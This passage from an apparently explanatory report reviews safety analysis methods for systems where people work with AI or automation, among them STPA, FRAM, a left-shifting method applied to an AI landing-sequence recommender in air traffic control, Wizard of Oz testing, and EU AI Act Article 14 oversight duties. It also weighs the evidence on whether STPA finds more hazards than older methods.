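Two of York's demonstrators used STPA on industrial machines. Preston and colleagues report that the SUCCESS team used it to identify potential accidents and their causes in quarrying. STPA suits that project's cooperating construction machines, which can collide even when each follows its instructions. The cobot project used STPA to analyse the hazards of a collaborative robot in a factory. It also worked on using cameras to detect people near the robot and on generating safety controllers, which need a list of hazards to control. The two projects show that engineers can apply STPA to such machines. However, Preston and colleagues do not list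 the hazards it found or compare it with another method, so they give no reason to think that it found more than another method would.

### FRAM and ordinary variation

An STPA team looks for actions that would be unsafe. A FRAM team starts from everyday work and asks how much each part of it, called a function, varies. The team describes every function by what starts it, what it produces, what must be in place beforehand, what resources it uses, what controls it and how much time it has. It then links the functions and looks for places where small variations could add up.

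Suppose a dispatcher shortens the opening questions on a busy night. The caller says less, so the software has fewer words to analyse and its alert comes later. By then the dispatcher has moved on to the address and treats the alert as a distraction. Nobody has broken a rule, and shortening the questions is a sensible way to reach the next caller sooner. The service could respond by testing the software on short calls or by keeping two of the questions fixed, even on busy nights.

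A FRAM map is only as good as the team's knowledge of how people really work, which the team could gather through interviews and observations organised with SEIPS. FRAM can also be combined with STPA, as in TIGARS, where the team used both to develop requirements for resilience.

### A landing sequence that keeps changing

STPA can cover a whole organisation, but designers may want to analyse one screen more closely. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a method for doing this earlier in development, which is what "left shifting" means. They treat the person and the machine as two decision-makers, each going through a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, possibly at very different speeds.

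The analysis has five steps:

1. Draw the two loops side by side.
2. Mark every point where one passes information to the other.
3. Apply a general list of failures to each of these points.
4. Turn the general failures into specific ones for this system.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

The general list includes questions about how often the machine's output is acceptable and whether its errors follow a pattern. It also covers whether the same input always gives the same output, and whether a small change in the input causes a large one in the output. Further questions are whether the machine reports its uncertainty and whether it gets worse gradually near the edge of its operating domain. The rest concern the person, who might use the output as intended, misuse it, abuse it or stop using it.

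Larwood and colleagues examine a hypothetical air traffic control system in which an AI recommends a landing order for aircraft. They based the case on an incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. When an unexpected aircraft asks to land, both the controller and the AI work out its place in the landing order. The AI then displays its recommendation, and the controller decides whether to follow it.

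One possible failure is that the recommended sequence keeps changing. Suppose two aircraft are due at the runway within a few seconds of each other, and the AI puts whichever it expects to arrive first at the front. Each new position report shifts its estimates slightly, and the order flips. The controller reads the sequence, starts to radio a pilot, looks back and finds that the order has changed. Every recommendation may be correct when it appears, so testing the AI's accuracy would not reveal the problem.

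A sequence that changes this often is hard to understand in time. According to Larwood and colleagues, the controller may give up on the AI and lose any help it could have offered in the emergency, or may follow the latest recommendation without understanding it.

Designers could make the display steadier by changing the order only when the new one saves at least, say, 30 seconds. This rule, called hysteresis, adds a hazard because the AI might keep an outdated order after an aircraft declares an emergency. It would therefore need an exception for emergencies. Larwood and colleagues also suggest training, safety margins around the operating domain, and monitoring for unusual patterns in how operators accept recommendations.

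The method is quick to understand and would suit the sepsis software or a remote operator's screen. But the example is illustrative, and the researchers, who work at Synoptix, do not test whether their questions find more problems than an experienced designer would. They intend the method to supplement human factors work. Their example does not cover the controller's shift or who decides how many controllers are on duty.

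### Testing a machine that does not exist

Wizard of Oz prototyping could show which of the two results is more likely. A hidden person would play the AI and send landing sequences to the controller's screen. In the WIZARD project, researchers evaluated this approach for future decision-making tools in air traffic control.

Designers can script the hidden person's mistakes to resemble the software's, much as the sepsis researchers scripted dangerous advice. Three groups of controllers could handle the same simulated emergency, with a sequence that stays the same for one group, changes every 30 seconds for another and changes every five seconds for the third. Researchers would record how long each controller took to decide and how often they ignored the screen.

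This kind of evidence can go straight into a safety case if the claim it supports is modest. Controllers in such a test know it is a test and use the tool for only an afternoon. The results may therefore show that a flickering sequence confuses people, but not how controllers will treat a steady one after a year.

### Revising assumptions in service

Some assumptions about people later stop being true. Waymo's confirmation checks at dark traffic signals, for example, worked well until a large power cut.

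*An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Post, Woods and IJtsma, 2025) describes a way to keep track of such assumptions. Assessors use a Design Characteristics Diagram and a What's Next Diagram to examine how the design helps people anticipate and control what happens in various scenarios. They use this analysis to make claims about how people will interact with the system, and record the context in which each claim holds. They repeat the process on a schedule and when a signal suggests that an assumption has failed.

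For a taxi fleet, one claim might be that an operator answers every request within ten seconds, given a certain number of cars and no more than a few requests a minute. The company could review this claim every time the fleet grows by a tenth. A sudden rise in waiting time during a small power cut would be a signal to review it early, and the safety case would then need an update even if nobody had been hurt. The process depends on somebody choosing the right signals, and on managers acting on them when that means hiring more people or running fewer cars.

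Hentati and Moldovan (2026), in *Integrating Human-Centred Design Approach Into the Safety Assurance of CCAM Systems*, list possible measurements for these signals in automated vehicles, drawn from the European project CERTAIN. They include how often drivers are wrong about which mode the car is in, how long they look away from the road, and how quickly they respond to a request. The list came from workshops and the literature, and the paper reports no test of it.

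The project also measures trust, acceptance and comfort. These matter to a carmaker, but a safety case should keep them separate from safety, because a driver who is very comfortable and trusts the car completely may have stopped checking it.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override or ignore it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Act also requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

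These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The listed uses include software that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, so a cardiac arrest alert would probably count. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars, ships or aircraft, because the Act leaves those mainly to their own safety laws.

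Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system, but sets no standard for how well they must do it. The doctors in the sepsis simulation could reject the advice, but they would still have let some dangerous recommendations go ahead. A company could meet much of the article with clear instructions, a training course and a stop button. STPA or a Wizard of Oz test would help the company find out whether the oversight works.

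### Whether these methods find more hazards

In their STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes that the others found and many more, and was "much less costly in terms of time and resources". They also report that in some cases an accident had already happened without the analysts knowing about it, and only STPA found the cause. The handbook leaves out the references that would make this impressive evidence, and it points readers to workshop presentations for some of the comparisons. Independent tests matter because Leveson developed the method.

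Results were more mixed in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), which compared STPA with two older methods. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) examines how each component could fail. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The researchers divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, applying each to a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes, and the system that warns pilots of a possible collision.

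| Method | Share of all safety requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced the most requirements and took the longest, but it still produced about 10% more requirements per minute than FMEA. The students had two hours for each task, so some may have run out of time with STPA.

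The first column adds up to 100%, so it compares the lengths of the lists and does not show whether the STPA lists contained everything in the others. In the second column, the STPA lists covered only 70% of the types of requirement, which suggests that they missed some of what the others contained. This conflicts with the handbook's claim, at least for beginners.

The comparison is based on nine group lists, and a longer list is not necessarily a better one. The researchers counted software requirements and did not test whether STPA finds more hazards involving operators or managers, which is the main reason to use it here. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner mention an earlier comparison on aircraft brakes in which STPA found human and operational hazards that a standard aviation process missed, but Leveson's own team carried it out.

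None of these comparisons shows fewer accidents. Such evidence would be hard to collect, because serious accidents are rare and a company that pays for STPA probably takes more care in other ways. Safety cases in general have the same problem. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that critics say organisations adopt safety cases because the approach seems sensible, and that there is little robust evidence that it works as a form of regulation.

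A more practical test would use past incidents. Researchers could give several teams a description of Waymo's service before the power cut, assign each team a different method, and count how many teams predict the backlog of requests. The team members would need to have no prior knowledge of the incident. This would test whether a method finds hazards that matter, but it would not prove that the method prevents accidents.

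### Cost, the analyst and when to stop

STPA and FRAM take time, and most demonstrators had small budgets. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes a version of STPA adapted to machine learning, which also covers how developers build the learned component. This version finds more hazards than standard STPA, but is more complex and takes longer.

The usual reply, that finding a hazard on paper costs less than redesigning a finished machine, is plausible for a hazard that would otherwise force a redesign. It is less plausible for one of many variations on a hazard the team already controls. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with no more than about seven to ten broad hazards and adding detail later. A small team could begin with the claim in its safety case that depends most on a person, such as the claim that a worker checks the aisle before restarting a robot.

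The result also depends on who does the analysis. Two teams may draw different control structures for the same control room, and a team of software engineers may leave the managers out. Thomas (2024) says newcomers need training and practice with a qualified instructor, which adds to the cost. Training helps people apply the method consistently, but the team also needs dispatchers to take part and explain how they work on a night shift. A people map can help the team notice who is missing.

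These methods also give a team no way to judge when it has found enough scenarios. A team can always find another one, and a team that stops because the money has run out can still describe its list as complete. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for causal scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly so that reviewers can look for gaps. This structure helps check that a team has considered every kind of cause in its own diagram, but it cannot reveal a person or machine that the diagram leaves out.

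Comparing the hazard lists of two independent teams would give a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards and the other finds 30, with 24 hazards on both lists. The first team found 24 of the second team's 30, or 80%. If it found 80% of all hazards, there are about 50. The two lists together contain 46, so both teams missed about four.

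The estimate assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find and that the teams think independently. Some hazards are hard for everyone to find, so the true number is probably higher. A small overlap would still be a clear warning. If only 10 hazards appeared on both lists, the estimate would rise to 120, and neither list would be a sound basis for a safety case.

Any of these methods can turn into paperwork. Habli and colleagues note that the review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 highlighted this risk for safety cases. They also describe workplaces where staff do not feel safe to disagree with an AI. An STPA table could include the requirement "the junior doctor may reject the advice" even though everyone on the ward knows that doing so would annoy the consultant. A partial remedy is to record such doubts as counter-arguments in the safety case and require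 evidence from the ward to answer them.

### York's planned framework

Preston and colleagues plan a human-centred assurance framework that would set out the processes and evidence needed to show that the parts of a work system interact safely. In February 2025 they had not yet written its first requirements, which they intended to do after their scoping review. They might then use focus groups and consensus work to settle the content. They also wanted the framework to fit with AMLAS and SACE.

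York has since published a structure that gives evidence about operators a place in the safety case, but it does not provide a method for collecting that evidence. Habli and colleagues, who include Sujan, propose a single safety argument that joins four parts: the ethics of using the AI, the safety of the whole system, the safety of models trained for one purpose, and the safety of general-purpose models. SACE supplies the basis for the second part, which also has to cover meaningful human oversight.

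York's July 2026 revision of SACE mainly changed the verification stage, with a few minor edits elsewhere, and left the warnings about handover in a note. If the planned framework turned those warnings into required steps and stated the kind of evidence needed for each, a team could no longer complete SACE without finding out whether its operators can take over.
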